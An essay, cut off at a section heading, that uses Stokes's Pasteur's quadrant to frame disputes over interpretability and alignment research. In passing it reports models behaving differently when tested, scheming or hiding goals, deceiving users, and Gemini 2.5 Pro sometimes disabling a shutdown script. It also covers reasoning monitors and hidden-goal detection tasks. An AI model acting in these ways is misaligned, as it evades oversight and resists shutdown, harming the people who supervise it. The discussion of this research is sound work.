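# Use-Inspired Basic Research and Pasteur's Quadrant as a Framing for AI Alignment Research

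## Stokes's scheme and the alignment research it is applied to

Pasteur's quadrant is a term from science policy for research that seeks both fundamental understanding and a practical use. Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton University, introduced it in the 1990s and named it after Louis Pasteur, the French chemist whose work on spoiled wine and diseased livestock laid the foundations of microbiology. The quadrant is one cell of a two-by-two table in which Stokes sorted research by whether it is inspired by a desire for fundamental understanding and whether it is inspired by a practical use.

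Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have used Stokes's table in a debate about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of them think this research goes best when it follows curiosity, while others think it should start from a stated path to impact. Stokes was writing about how the US government should fund science, and he was arguing against a report that was then almost fifty years old.

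### What Vannevar Bush claimed

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US government's wartime research office, how the country could carry the benefits of that research into peacetime. Bush answered in July 1945 with a report, *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945). Stokes gave his reading of the report in a talk on 9 December 1994, which appears on its own as *Completing the Bush Model* and, with the discussion that followed, in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994). On his reading, the scientists around Bush wanted federal funding to continue after the war, but with less federal control over the content of research. Bush had to justify this arrangement because governments do not usually fund work while reducing their control over it.

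Bush made two claims about basic research: that it "is performed without thought of practical ends" and that it "is the pacemaker of technological progress." He connected them with an argument about averages. Nobody can accurately predict what a particular investigation will yield, but across many investigations some fraction is certain to yield something highly useful. Bush expected progress on heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in subjects unrelated to those diseases, perhaps to the surprise of the discoverer. By this argument, a government that wants cures should fund science broadly and let scientists choose their own subjects. Bush called the knowledge they produce "scientific capital," which applied researchers draw on when they need a complete answer to a specific problem.

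Stokes observed that each claim came to be pictured along a single dimension. "Without thought of practical ends" became a spectrum from basic to applied research, on which moving toward one end means moving away from the other. "Pacemaker" became the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to products. Stokes also credited Bush with a version of Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. In Bush's version, applied research drives out pure research when the two are mixed. If that were right, practical people would themselves benefit from being kept away from basic scientists.

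Bush's view was less tidy than the diagrams suggest. He conceded that much of the research in government agencies was "intermediate in character" between basic and applied, and that its practical objectives commonly required long investigation of fundamentals. Stokes denied that Bush meant "without thought of practical ends" as a definition, since Bush distinguished basic research by its search for general laws. Backhouse and Maas, in their study of one of Bush's committees, note that historians have disagreed about whether the report affirmed the linear model at all. It is safer to attribute the model to policymakers' reading of Bush than to Bush himself.

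The split between basic and applied research is older than the term "basic research", which Kaldewey and Schauz, historians of the concept, say became predominant in the years after 1945. The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant*, a summary and critique of Stokes's book, follows him in tracing the split to the Greek distinction between *episteme*, scientific knowledge, and *techne*, the practical arts, and from there through the German research university to the United States. Stokes gives a political explanation for why the doctrine that technology ultimately comes from pure research was accepted so readily. Bush had proposed one national foundation with wide responsibilities and a director chosen by its own board, but that plan failed. Nuclear science went to the new Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, military science to the Department of Defense in 1947, and medical research to the National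 Institutes of Health. When the National Science Foundation finally opened in 1950, it had little left to fund except pure research in universities, so it could easily endorse the doctrine. Stokes thought the doctrine would have broken down if Bush had got his broad foundation, because that foundation would have had to serve all the government's practical needs.

The doctrine gained support instead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States raised budgets for almost every branch of science, not only rocketry, expecting the research to eventually produce new technology.

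### Folding the line

Stokes's case against a spectrum from basic to applied research starts with Pasteur, who does not fit on it. The mature Pasteur wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and also to deal with silkworm disease, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and the spoilage of milk, wine and vinegar. Stokes said that Pasteur in these years "never did a study that was not applied" while laying out a whole branch of science.

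The Roots of Progress describes two episodes from Pasteur's career. In the first, he took on the mundane engineering job of improving how French producers made wine, beer and vinegar. In the process, he showed the role of microbes in fermentation and discovered that some organisms live without oxygen. Decades later, while he was studying livestock diseases, a botched experiment gave him the clue that led to the first engineered vaccine. Stokes thought such work combined the aims of understanding and use so completely that nobody could understand the science without knowing its uses, but The Roots of Progress interprets the same episodes as quick switches from one aim to the other.

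Pasteur cared intensely about both goals, so he belongs near both the basic and the applied ends of the spectrum. The middle is for someone who cares moderately about each. A single line can't represent his position, because it would have to place him at two points at once.

The repair is to take hold of the line at its midpoint and swing the basic half upward through ninety degrees. The basic half now forms a vertical axis, the applied half a horizontal one, and the old midpoint is the corner where they meet. Suppose the line ran from −1 at the basic end to +1 at the applied end, with Pasteur at both. After the fold he has a height of 1 and a breadth of 1, and the two points have become the two coordinates of one point in a plane. Height stands for how far the quest for understanding drives the work, breadth for how far considerations of use do. Cutting each axis in two gives the table:

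| | **Considerations of use? No** | **Considerations of use? Yes** |
|---|---|---|
| **Quest for fundamental understanding? Yes** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Quest for fundamental understanding? No** | (no name) | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in view as he worked toward a model of the atom. By Stokes's account, Thomas Edison was in such a rush to develop commercial electric light that he never allowed himself or his staff at Menlo Park five minutes to consider the deeper significance of what they were finding. Stokes's examples of work in Pasteur's quadrant also include the physics of Lord Kelvin, which owed a good deal to industry and the needs of empire, and the economics of John Maynard Keynes, who wanted to understand how economies move in order to end the misery of depression. Stokes even claimed that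 every basic discipline owes its modern form in part to use-inspired basic research.

Stokes expanded the talk into a book, *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), which is the version later writers cite. The book argues that actual scientific experience contradicts the belief that understanding and use inherently conflict, a thesis Klahr (2019) quotes in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*.

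### How to read the table

The table is easy to misread in ways that matter once people start sorting AI research with it.

Stokes saw no reason to treat either question as yes-or-no, and remarked that he did so because the whole world loves dichotomies. The underlying plane is continuous, and Washington State Magazine's *Pasteur's Quadrant* describes him placing scientists on it by the relative weight of the two concerns in their work, with Bohr high and far to the left and Edison low and far to the right. A scientist's position can also change. The young Pasteur was a crystallographer who took up the puzzle of racemic acid on what Stokes called a pure voyage of discovery, and the quadrant is named for his later work.

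Stokes's axes classify research by what inspires it, not by its results. He placed Bohr's work on the atom in the pure basic cell even though Bohr's ideas changed the world. He classed Edison as a pure applied researcher even though Edison observed a fundamental phenomenon. Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed a current now called the Edison effect, recorded it in his notebook and went on with his work. Stokes repeated a remark by the historian of technology Nathan Rosenberg that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize with J. J. Thomson for discovering the electron if he had followed up the observation. Edison remained a pure applied researcher because the observation didn't change what he did next. Later usefulness therefore doesn't show that a line of research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, since plenty of pure basic research also proves useful later, as Bush argued.

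According to Klahr's account of the book, Stokes placed in the unnamed cell the systematic study of particular phenomena by people who seek neither a general explanation nor a use. He mentioned the research on markings and distribution behind Peterson's guide to North American birds, and thought that bird watchers might like to call the cell Peterson's quadrant. On a line from basic to applied, research that becomes less basic must become more applied, so nothing can be low on both. The research behind the bird guide is low on both, so the table has two dimensions and cannot be reduced to a single line.

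Stokes did not rank the cells of his table. Klahr complains that writers who reproduce it often add arrows pointing up and to the right, as though all research should end in Pasteur's quadrant. Stokes drew no such arrows. In a talk at a science policy meeting in April 1994, he argued for use-inspired research but also strongly commended research driven by curiosity alone, according to AIP's *AAAS Colloquium* (1994). He did want Pasteur's quadrant to get more attention, and he wanted funders to combine judgements of social need with judgements of scientific promise.

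### Two loosely coupled trajectories

The table does not show how research in one cell feeds research in another. The linear model addressed that question, and Stokes proposed a separate model to replace it.

Stokes asked his audience to picture two rising curves, one for scientific understanding and one for technological know-how. Understanding sometimes grows through pure science with little contribution from technology, and know-how often grows through design, engineering and tinkering at the bench without new science. At other times one curve strongly affects the other, in either direction, and use-inspired basic research is often the link. Klahr thinks the book's diagram of these influences is more important than its famous table. He adds his own example of technology influencing science, the direction that Bush's readers tended to forget. Practical problems with the power networks that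 Edison built eventually led to highly abstract mathematics of network complexity.

Stokes's own example was Irving Langmuir, who studied the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric and other firms made. Stokes allowed that nature may have produced similar surfaces, but no one had seen one before the components existed. Langmuir worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize for it, and laid the basis for patents that secured General Electric's market position for years. The linear model does not account for this sequence, because the technology came before the science that explained it. Stokes expected more such cases because science was increasingly based on technology, a trend far fewer people had noticed than the growing basis of technology in science.

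This is the most suggestive part of the talk for the study of AI systems, since trained neural networks also could not be observed until engineers built them. But the Langmuir example shows less than it may seem to, because a science can take its subject from technology without being guided by a use. Someone might study the surfaces of General Electric's components purely out of fascination, and Stokes did say that Langmuir "became fascinated". The patents do not settle the matter, because they are results of the research and do not show what motivated it. Stokes evidently did not regard Langmuir as a pure scientist, since AIP's account of the April meeting has him listing Langmuir with Pasteur, Faraday and Kelvin as people whose discoveries came from research with a practical inspiration. Showing that a use guided Langmuir's research would require evidence about how he chose his experiments,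 and the talk offers none.

### A test in two parts

Stokes never turned the table into a procedure, but one phrase comes close. Pasteur's quadrant, he said, is for work that is "directly influenced in its course" by the quest for understanding and by the quest for use. The word to hold on to is *course*. It implies a test:

1. Remove the use. Would the course of the work change?
2. Remove the wish to understand. Would the course of the work change?

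Use-inspired basic research seeks both practical use and fundamental understanding. Bohr's search for a model of the atom was aimed at understanding alone. Edison wanted a working lamp, and the notebook entry about the filament is strong evidence that he was not also looking for fundamental understanding. Pasteur's work had both aims. He would have been studying something else, perhaps still crystals, if vinegar makers and sheep farmers had not had problems to solve. He also wanted to understand what he studied, so he did not stop at the first treatment that kept wine from spoiling.

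The test is stricter than asking people about their motives. A chemist may sincerely hope to cure cancer, and say so in every grant proposal, yet choose the same experiments as a colleague with no such hope. By this test, her work is pure basic research. An observer can apply the test by looking at which question the researcher took up next, when she stopped, and what she accepted as an answer.

This counterfactual test has weaknesses. Nobody can observe how Pasteur's career would have gone without the vinegar makers, so every answer is a judgement. Because the axes are matters of degree, the useful question is usually how much the course of the research would change.

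The answer can also depend on whether the question is about one project or a whole field. Stokes mentioned a *Fortune* reporter who went to a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society and found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80 percent of the papers. Without the navy's interest, a good part of that physics might never have been done, yet the navy's needs may not have influenced the direction of any of the papers. A field can be funded for its expected use without that use shaping the individual projects. AI research is often funded because of concern about safety, so anyone who applies the test to it has to say whether they are classifying a project or the field.

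### Alignment, interpretability, agent theory and impact stories

Alignment researchers want to prevent AI systems from pursuing something other than what their developers and users intend, but it is hard to say which research counts as work on that problem. In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that one cannot sort research by its effects, because the effects are hard to foresee and alignment researchers disagree about which of them are good. A commenter on the post instead defines alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replies that this definition depends entirely on people's motives, and that science has done better by judging the work. Neither mentions Stokes, but they are discussing a problem close to his. The commenter says that a person with a purely intrinsic interest in neural networks is doing "basic science"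 and not alignment. Stokes's scheme would put that person's research in Bohr's cell.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. A training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, so developers can observe what it does without knowing how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that figures most in the dispute, tries to recover the algorithms inside a network from the bottom up. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, divides interpretability researchers into those who want to deploy AI safely and those who want a complete science of neural networks, but says mechanistic interpretability blurs the line because it aims for both. The uses listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) include detecting hidden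 behaviours and removing dangerous capabilities.

Agent theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed systems in general. Its alignment branch is called agent foundations. An interpretability researcher studies a particular trained model, whereas an agent theorist asks what it means for any system to have a goal, or to keep one while the system changes, and can work on this without a model. Ngo says that wanting to understand how agency works is a big motivation for many researchers in agent foundations.

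An impact story, also called a theory of impact or a theory of change, explains in advance how a piece of research would reduce the risks from AI. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by the company's mechanistic interpretability team, contains a short one. The team wants to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are, which requires models that do not act differently when tested. So the team takes a current model that does change its behaviour under test and tries to suppress the change. Suppressing it is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress toward a goal that nobody can test directly yet. Impact stories can be less specific. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) disagreed with most of the twenty that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had listed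 for the field.

### The dispute

Ngo replied "Strong disagree" in the comments under Charbel-Raphaël's post. He objected to the method more than the verdicts. He argued that going through theories of impact is the wrong way to reason about novel science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Bush said something similar about the results of any one investigation.

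The DeepMind team, by contrast, gave up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal, partly because it found the progress disappointing. It now recommends that researchers ground their projects in a goal that matters for safety and in a proxy task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly calls on the field to judge explanations by what they enable people to do as well as by how well they explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concedes that the field still has no well-considered answer to the question of which goals it should pursue.

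The position paper *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* applies Stokes's scheme to interpretability. It argues that the dispute between pragmatic work with simple techniques and ambitious work on new tools and theory closely mirrors the older one over applied and basic science, and that the two approaches can be combined in the same way. It recommends that researchers pick practical problems and aim to understand them deeply.

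Ngo and DeepMind's team both want AI to go well and both value understanding, though, so it would be a mistake to put Ngo in Bohr's cell and DeepMind in Edison's and then call for a Pasteur to reconcile them. Ngo wrote *Defining alignment research* to say which research helps prevent misalignment, which is a practical use. DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven projects, provided that the researcher starts in a promising setting, limits the time (the team aims for two weeks) and then finds a proxy task to check the insight against. Ngo and the team disagree about whether researchers should choose their next experiment based on the wish for AI to go well, and whether a researcher who cannot yet say how the work would help has a reason to stop.

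## The view that curiosity should lead

If Ngo is right, such a researcher has no reason to stop, and asking her for an impact story can do harm. He made this argument in two comments, one under Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 post and the other under the DeepMind team's statement in December 2025.

In the 2023 comment, Ngo asked readers to imagine someone listing the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify the practical use of astronomy. In 2025 he used Newton and Darwin to illustrate what he called a provocative version of his claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. On his account, Newton would have struggled to predict how an understanding of mechanics would change the world, especially before he had the theory, which is when a funder would have wanted the prediction.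 It would have been even harder if he had considered only plans he expected to work within ten years.

If Ngo is right, a funder who requires impact stories will keep projects with modest, visible uses and reject projects whose uses nobody can foresee yet, including the ones that would have mattered most. Writing the stories more carefully would not fix this, because the necessary information does not exist yet.

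Ngo also thinks that reasoning about impact affects the researchers themselves. He expects four habits to steer them away from important scientific contributions: focusing on theories of change, trying to have the most impact, looking for their comparative advantage, and wanting work to pay off in ten years. He says such contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. A ten-year limit would also create a sense of scarcity and tension. These habits would harm even a researcher whose project has a good impact story, since she may drop a strange result that doesn't fit the story.

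Ngo proposes an alternative he calls forward-chaining, in which a researcher starts from what she can investigate now and looks for lines of work that give useful feedback and a starting point for understanding the world better. Backchaining means starting from the outcome she wants and working backwards to what she should do today. Ngo thinks alignment researchers backchain too much and most machine learning researchers too little. He called interpretability the best bet for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and said this was enough to recommend it. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

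Vaintrob gives similar advice in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*. He would rather see researchers fill gaps in knowledge than write a plan for how, say, measuring creativity in image models will save the world. But he tells them to avoid work that is too abstract or speculative.

Charbel-Raphaël replied to Ngo that the argument proves too much, because it would protect any research agenda from criticism. He saw no way to judge whether a direction is promising except by looking at its particular difficulties. Alignment researchers also already know which use they want, which is not true of Ngo's example of electricity, whose uses were completely open in 1750, when nobody studying it was looking for a way to light streets. An impact story in alignment only has to connect the work to the known use. Ngo answered elsewhere in the thread that nobody can see that connection until someone invents the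 technique. This is plausible for a new technique, but it is a weaker claim than the one about Newton, who could not have named the use at all.

### Galileo's telescope

Galileo is also the main example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, wrote it in response to the DeepMind team's change of direction, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

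Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of the Venetian glassmakers of Murano, who in 1600 were making lenses for spectacles. Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in June 1609, built his own within days, and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw moons around Jupiter, which Bau counts as the first direct evidence for Copernicus's view that the Earth goes around the Sun.

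A reader objected that Bau had made this sound like idle curiosity. Galileo had wrestled for years with the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and revised the passage to say more about Copernicus.

Galileo had a question and a reason to think his instrument would help answer it, so he is a poor model for someone who wants to explore without a question in mind. But he had no practical use for the answer, and an impact story would have required one. Stokes would presumably have put his astronomy in the same quadrant as Bohr's work on the atom. The telescope itself did have practical uses. A spectacle maker had tried to patent the spyglass, and Galileo had persuaded the Venetian Senate of its military value before curiosity led him to point it at the sky.

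Bau does not want curiosity to direct the whole field. His lab does three kinds of interpretability research, and the kind he ranks highest has a practical purpose, which is to help people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable. He asks researchers to take a moment to follow their curiosity while they continue their practical work.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended what he calls ambitious interpretability, which aims for the complete reverse-engineering that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao's opponents point out that less demanding methods already give results. For instance, to stop a model from behaving differently when tested, a researcher can find a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to detecting a possible test and subtract it, without knowing how the detection works.

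Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can add print statements, run the program, and guess from the output what went wrong. Each run gives her a little information, and she chooses what to print based on assumptions that may be the source of the problem. With a debugger, she can pause the program and inspect its state directly, and she often discovers that she was wrong about something she had never thought to check. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when behaviour alone cannot settle a question. For example, a model that behaves well because its developers aligned it may look just like one that does so because it is scheming, or hiding its real aims until it can act on them.

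This is a good argument for looking inside models, but a weaker one for seeking *complete* understanding. Programmers often use debuggers on software they only partly understand. A debugger is also useful because it shows the program in terms that a person chose, such as named variables. Researchers can already read every number inside a neural network, but they lack a translation of those numbers into terms people understand.

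Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones. Researchers who know why a fix works can say which changes would break it, which is hard to do if they found the fix by trial and error. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise describes his position as a long-term bet that deeper understanding will generalise across changes in models. The risk is that explanations of today's models could go out of date too. When Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his post more than a year later, he found that interpretability had still not reliably predicted future systems.

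A common complaint about such long-term work is that nobody can tell whether it is getting anywhere. Gao disagrees, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out two kinds of measure that he proposes:

- **Feature quality.** A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to stand for a concept. Researchers write down what they think it stands for, then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active.
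- **Circuit faithfulness.** A circuit is a set of components that is supposed to produce some behaviour. Researchers intervene on the network to check that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and also necessary for it.

Methods still do badly on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao would start with looser versions and tighten them as the methods improve. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* shows some progress, describing a very small circuit for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. But Gao acknowledges that the methods still have far to go. For example, Charbel-Raphaël's review reports that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into features, reproduced only about 65 percent of the variance in that activity, and he expected a model rebuilt from those features to perform very poorly.

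These measures address the complaint about feedback, but they measure whether an explanation is correct, and a correct explanation may still be useless for safety. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one side urges researchers to do immediately useful work, partly because a field is healthier when people can evaluate its results simply. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the opposite warning. Methods that look inside a model take more work than methods that don't, so if both have to compete on the same practical task, only work that beats the simpler baseline will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

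### Three claims that can fail separately

Three claims support the view that curiosity should lead: that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough, that curious people do better work, and that the largest gains come from understanding. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, though people tend to accept or reject them together.

A good record of impact stories that came true would count against Ngo's claim about foresight, and Pasteur is an awkward case for that claim. Pasteur could not have foreseen the botched experiment that led to his vaccine, but the vaccine was for the use he had intended all along, against the livestock diseases he was already studying.

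Charbel-Raphaël's review is a small test of the same claim in AI safety. He went through his 2023 judgements and thought many had held up, which suggests that people can foresee something about the usefulness of research. But sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and he wrote that he had wrongly dismissed the value of understanding models. He had also become more sympathetic to exploratory work that might open up options nobody knows about yet. I would not put much weight on the score, because he was grading himself, and over a much shorter period than Ngo has in mind. His concession about understanding is more telling, because he had argued the other side.

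Induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are another example of a discovery that found a use later. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, their discovery led to better designs for a different family of networks. This gives Ngo's view only limited support, because better designs make AI more capable but do not obviously make it safer.

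The claim that curious people do better work is about psychology, and it could hold even if every use were foreseeable. The evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that the most productive intellectual environments strongly encourage unusual thinking, and mentions the early days of the forum LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. But both attracted unusual people, so it is hard to know how much the freedom added. A fair test would compare researchers of similar ability, only some of whom had to justify their projects by impact. The claim would be weaker if those who had to justify their projects made equally deep discoveries, or if those who didn't more often lost months to questions that led nowhere, a risk the DeepMind team already worries about.

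The claim that the largest gains come from understanding would look wrong if simple fixes kept working across several generations of very different models, or if researchers fully explained a model and could do nothing new with the explanation. The evidence so far is not encouraging for Gao. Charbel-Raphaël wrote in his review that he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical ones at a practical goal on a realistic task. But Gao's argument is about future models on which the simple methods fail, so poor results on current models can't refute it.

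Gao's case for ambitious interpretability does not depend on the claim about foresight. He names a use, finding out whether a model is scheming, and explains how understanding would serve it. His case is therefore an impact story and would satisfy a funder who required one. Ngo's objection to impact stories has to rest on the other two claims, about foresight and about what curiosity does for researchers.

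### The exchange over "marginalist" work

Ngo's 2025 comment also criticised the wider field, where it seemed to him that everyone had given up. He thought a generation of AI safety researchers had adopted a "marginalist" mindset, looking for small reductions in risk and no longer aspiring to solve misalignment. An earlier generation had at least aimed at fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence.

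Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginalist approaches, and that many people believe such approaches can reduce the risk substantially without anyone understanding intelligence from first principles. Another commenter agreed and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment. This commenter thought massive shifts in scientific thinking might reduce risk even more, or might waste a great deal of time.

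Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" was a poor word because he had used it both for work that is mainly useful in politics, such as producing evidence to persuade governments, and for work that tries to make models more aligned by engineering. He wanted a scientific approach, and said two signs of one were that the work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeded, people would know in advance that it had. He worried that pragmatic interpretability would slide from engineering into politics. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently under test could help fix misaligned models, but it could also end up producing better evidence to show politicians and the leaders of AI companies.

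Using the new vocabulary, Shah restated his point about progress and added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science. He had already mentioned several methods that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He accepted that such methods might work even if no one could know beforehand that they had solved the problem. Ngo agreed that they might, but he called this getting lucky and preferred not to rely on it.

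Ngo also denied believing that everyone will die unless someone works out intelligence from first principles. He put the probability of catastrophe below 50 percent, which surprised Shah, who argued that it fits badly with a low opinion of engineering. Shah thinks of the probability of success in a complex situation as a logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* stands for how well people have prepared. Suppose some engineering work adds 0.4 to *x*. That would raise *p* from 5 percent to only about 7 percent, but from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Someone who thinks success and failure are both quite likely should therefore expect modest improvements to help a lot.

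Shah mentioned a few ways to escape this conclusion, but he found them exotic. One was that people have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's view seems close to that. Ngo said he was confused about whether much of the field's work was good, bad or neither, including model evaluations, almost all governance work, and the standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers. On the curve, he doesn't know whether such work raises or lowers *x* by 0.4. Shah agreed that any part of the safety community has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but he expects engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

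Ngo answers that a contribution is robustly positive only if the researcher is trying to do something principled. He named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that meet this standard. But calling a field robustly positive means predicting the effects of its research, which Ngo had argued is nearly impossible for the most important research. He could reply that it is easier to predict whether knowledge will help than how. That may be true, but he would need to argue for it, because people can also use a better understanding of neural networks to build more powerful ones.

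## The view that research should start from an impact story

People who ask researchers for an impact story usually argue that few people work on alignment, that time may be short, and that a year spent on one question can't be spent on another. They ask a researcher to explain why her project would reduce the risks from AI more than her next best option, without expecting her to foresee a breakthrough. They want the explanation early enough for other people to find flaws in it.

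### The critique of 2023

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël looked for flaws in the impact stories that interpretability researchers were already using. Nanda's list of twenty such stories included predicting what future AI systems will do, catching deceptive models, giving regulators a way to audit models, and learning new facts from a model's internals without deploying it. Charbel-Raphaël asked whether the research would produce these benefits, and whether something else would produce them sooner.

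Nanda illustrated the story about prediction with induction heads, which appear when a model in training suddenly gets better at continuing patterns. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers could see the sudden gain by measuring the model's performance as it trained, and that they learned from interpretability only which components appeared at the same time. He thought researchers generally used interpretability to explain such phenomena after finding them by other means.

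Deception mattered more because Charbel-Raphaël thought detecting it was the field's main motivation. One plan, known as enumerative safety, was to list every feature in a model and look for the dangerous ones. He thought this plan was doomed because a single feature is neither good nor bad. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on a model that would seize power given the chance but has never had one. Such a model need not be planning anything, so a search of its internals might find no plan. Charbel-Raphaël expected people to catch deception sooner by prompting models and reading their written reasoning.

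He made similar comparisons throughout the post, arguing, for instance, that governance work is a more direct way to help AI companies cooperate. He also thought that listing benefits was not enough without an argument that they outweigh the risk of helping developers make models more powerful.

The strongest part of the critique is comparing a project with its alternatives, which can be done even when nobody knows how large the project's benefit would be. Charbel-Raphaël's argument was weaker where he inferred what interpretability could do from what it had done so far. He doubted that people could learn much new from a model's internals, partly because a study of the chess program AlphaZero had found only concepts that people already knew. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Schut and colleagues have since found new chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players can learn.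 This finding does not reduce the risks from AI, but it shows that a step he thought unpromising is possible.

He also had a lot to prove because he criticised nearly every story at once. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that he had three valid general reasons for doubt, but points out that a critique this broad has to show that interpretability would not noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of possible worlds. A defender can answer it with plausible assumptions based on current models. Asking for an impact story one project at a time is easier.

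### From a goal to a test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team starts from an impact story, and it wants each project to pass a test as well as have a good argument. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on technical measures, and later felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It concluded that researchers easily fool themselves, and the procedure in its December 2025 statement is meant to prevent that.

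The most structured projects start with a theory of change for how to safely reach a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Catching a scheming model, for example, is too broad a goal to work on directly, so the researchers pick a stepping stone, which the team calls a North Star, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. In a talk about the change of direction, Nanda described the choice as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help, then narrows it to what is on the critical path, then to what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and finally to what they can study on today's models.

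The researchers next turn the North Star into a proxy task. Here, one group can train a current model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who don't know the goal can try to discover it. The team considers a proxy good if success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they should find another task. Nanda explained that they need the task to help find out whether an insight is true, and the North Star to make it useful, since a true insight can still be useless.

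They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team admits it is biased towards fancy techniques. When it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, reading the model's reasoning and rewording the instructions were enough to explain the behaviour without looking inside the model. The team wants people to develop better methods after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters.

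Time limits apply mainly to exploration. The team recommends stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is, and discussing the results with someone outside the project at the deadline. A researcher who has found no proxy task by then may extend the deadline once. The team prefers work that could prove useful within about ten years, but says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps. It accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, takes longer.

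Throughout the project, the researchers have to check that the proxy still tracks the North Star. The danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that detects lying only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the team's approach, describes this as the one risk that affects the whole framework.

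This check is the hardest part of the procedure to do well. Nobody can measure progress on the North Star directly, so researchers have to judge whether the proxy still tracks it, and they have an interest in deciding that it does. The team tells researchers to try to break their own results and test on different kinds of data. Sometimes it recommends waiting for more capable models because today's proxies are too poor.

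### How much room this leaves for curiosity

In what the team calls a focused project, the proxy task determines what the researchers do next. The theory of change usually stays the same throughout, though the researchers may refine the North Star or the proxy. They can still be curious about methods. In one focused project the team supervised, the researchers tried several failed ideas and several datasets before finding a method that worked.

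In an exploratory project, the team follows its curiosity and does not need an impact story for its particular question. It does need a setting in which progress looks useful from several points of view, such as models that reason at length before answering, or real cases of a deployed model deceiving someone. Tiny language models don't qualify because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced models, so the team wants a more convincing impact story from anyone who studies them. The team may choose the proxy task at the end to fit its findings. This task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking the prediction.

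The team therefore asks for less than Ngo's objection suggests. An exploratory researcher can find out what her discovery is good for after she has made it. But she must show signs of progress within weeks, and someone like Newton, who needed years of work to reach a theory, might have failed that check. The team replies that she can continue as long as she decides to do so consciously. It thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too early.

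A group at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey works with even fewer constraints. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. The main example in the DeepMind team's statement is his group's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. That work began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in deployment. The DeepMind team attributes the group's success to good research taste and early access to new models, and doubts that most readers have these advantages. That may be right, but work that began this way is awkward evidence for starting from a goal.

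### The argument from the margin

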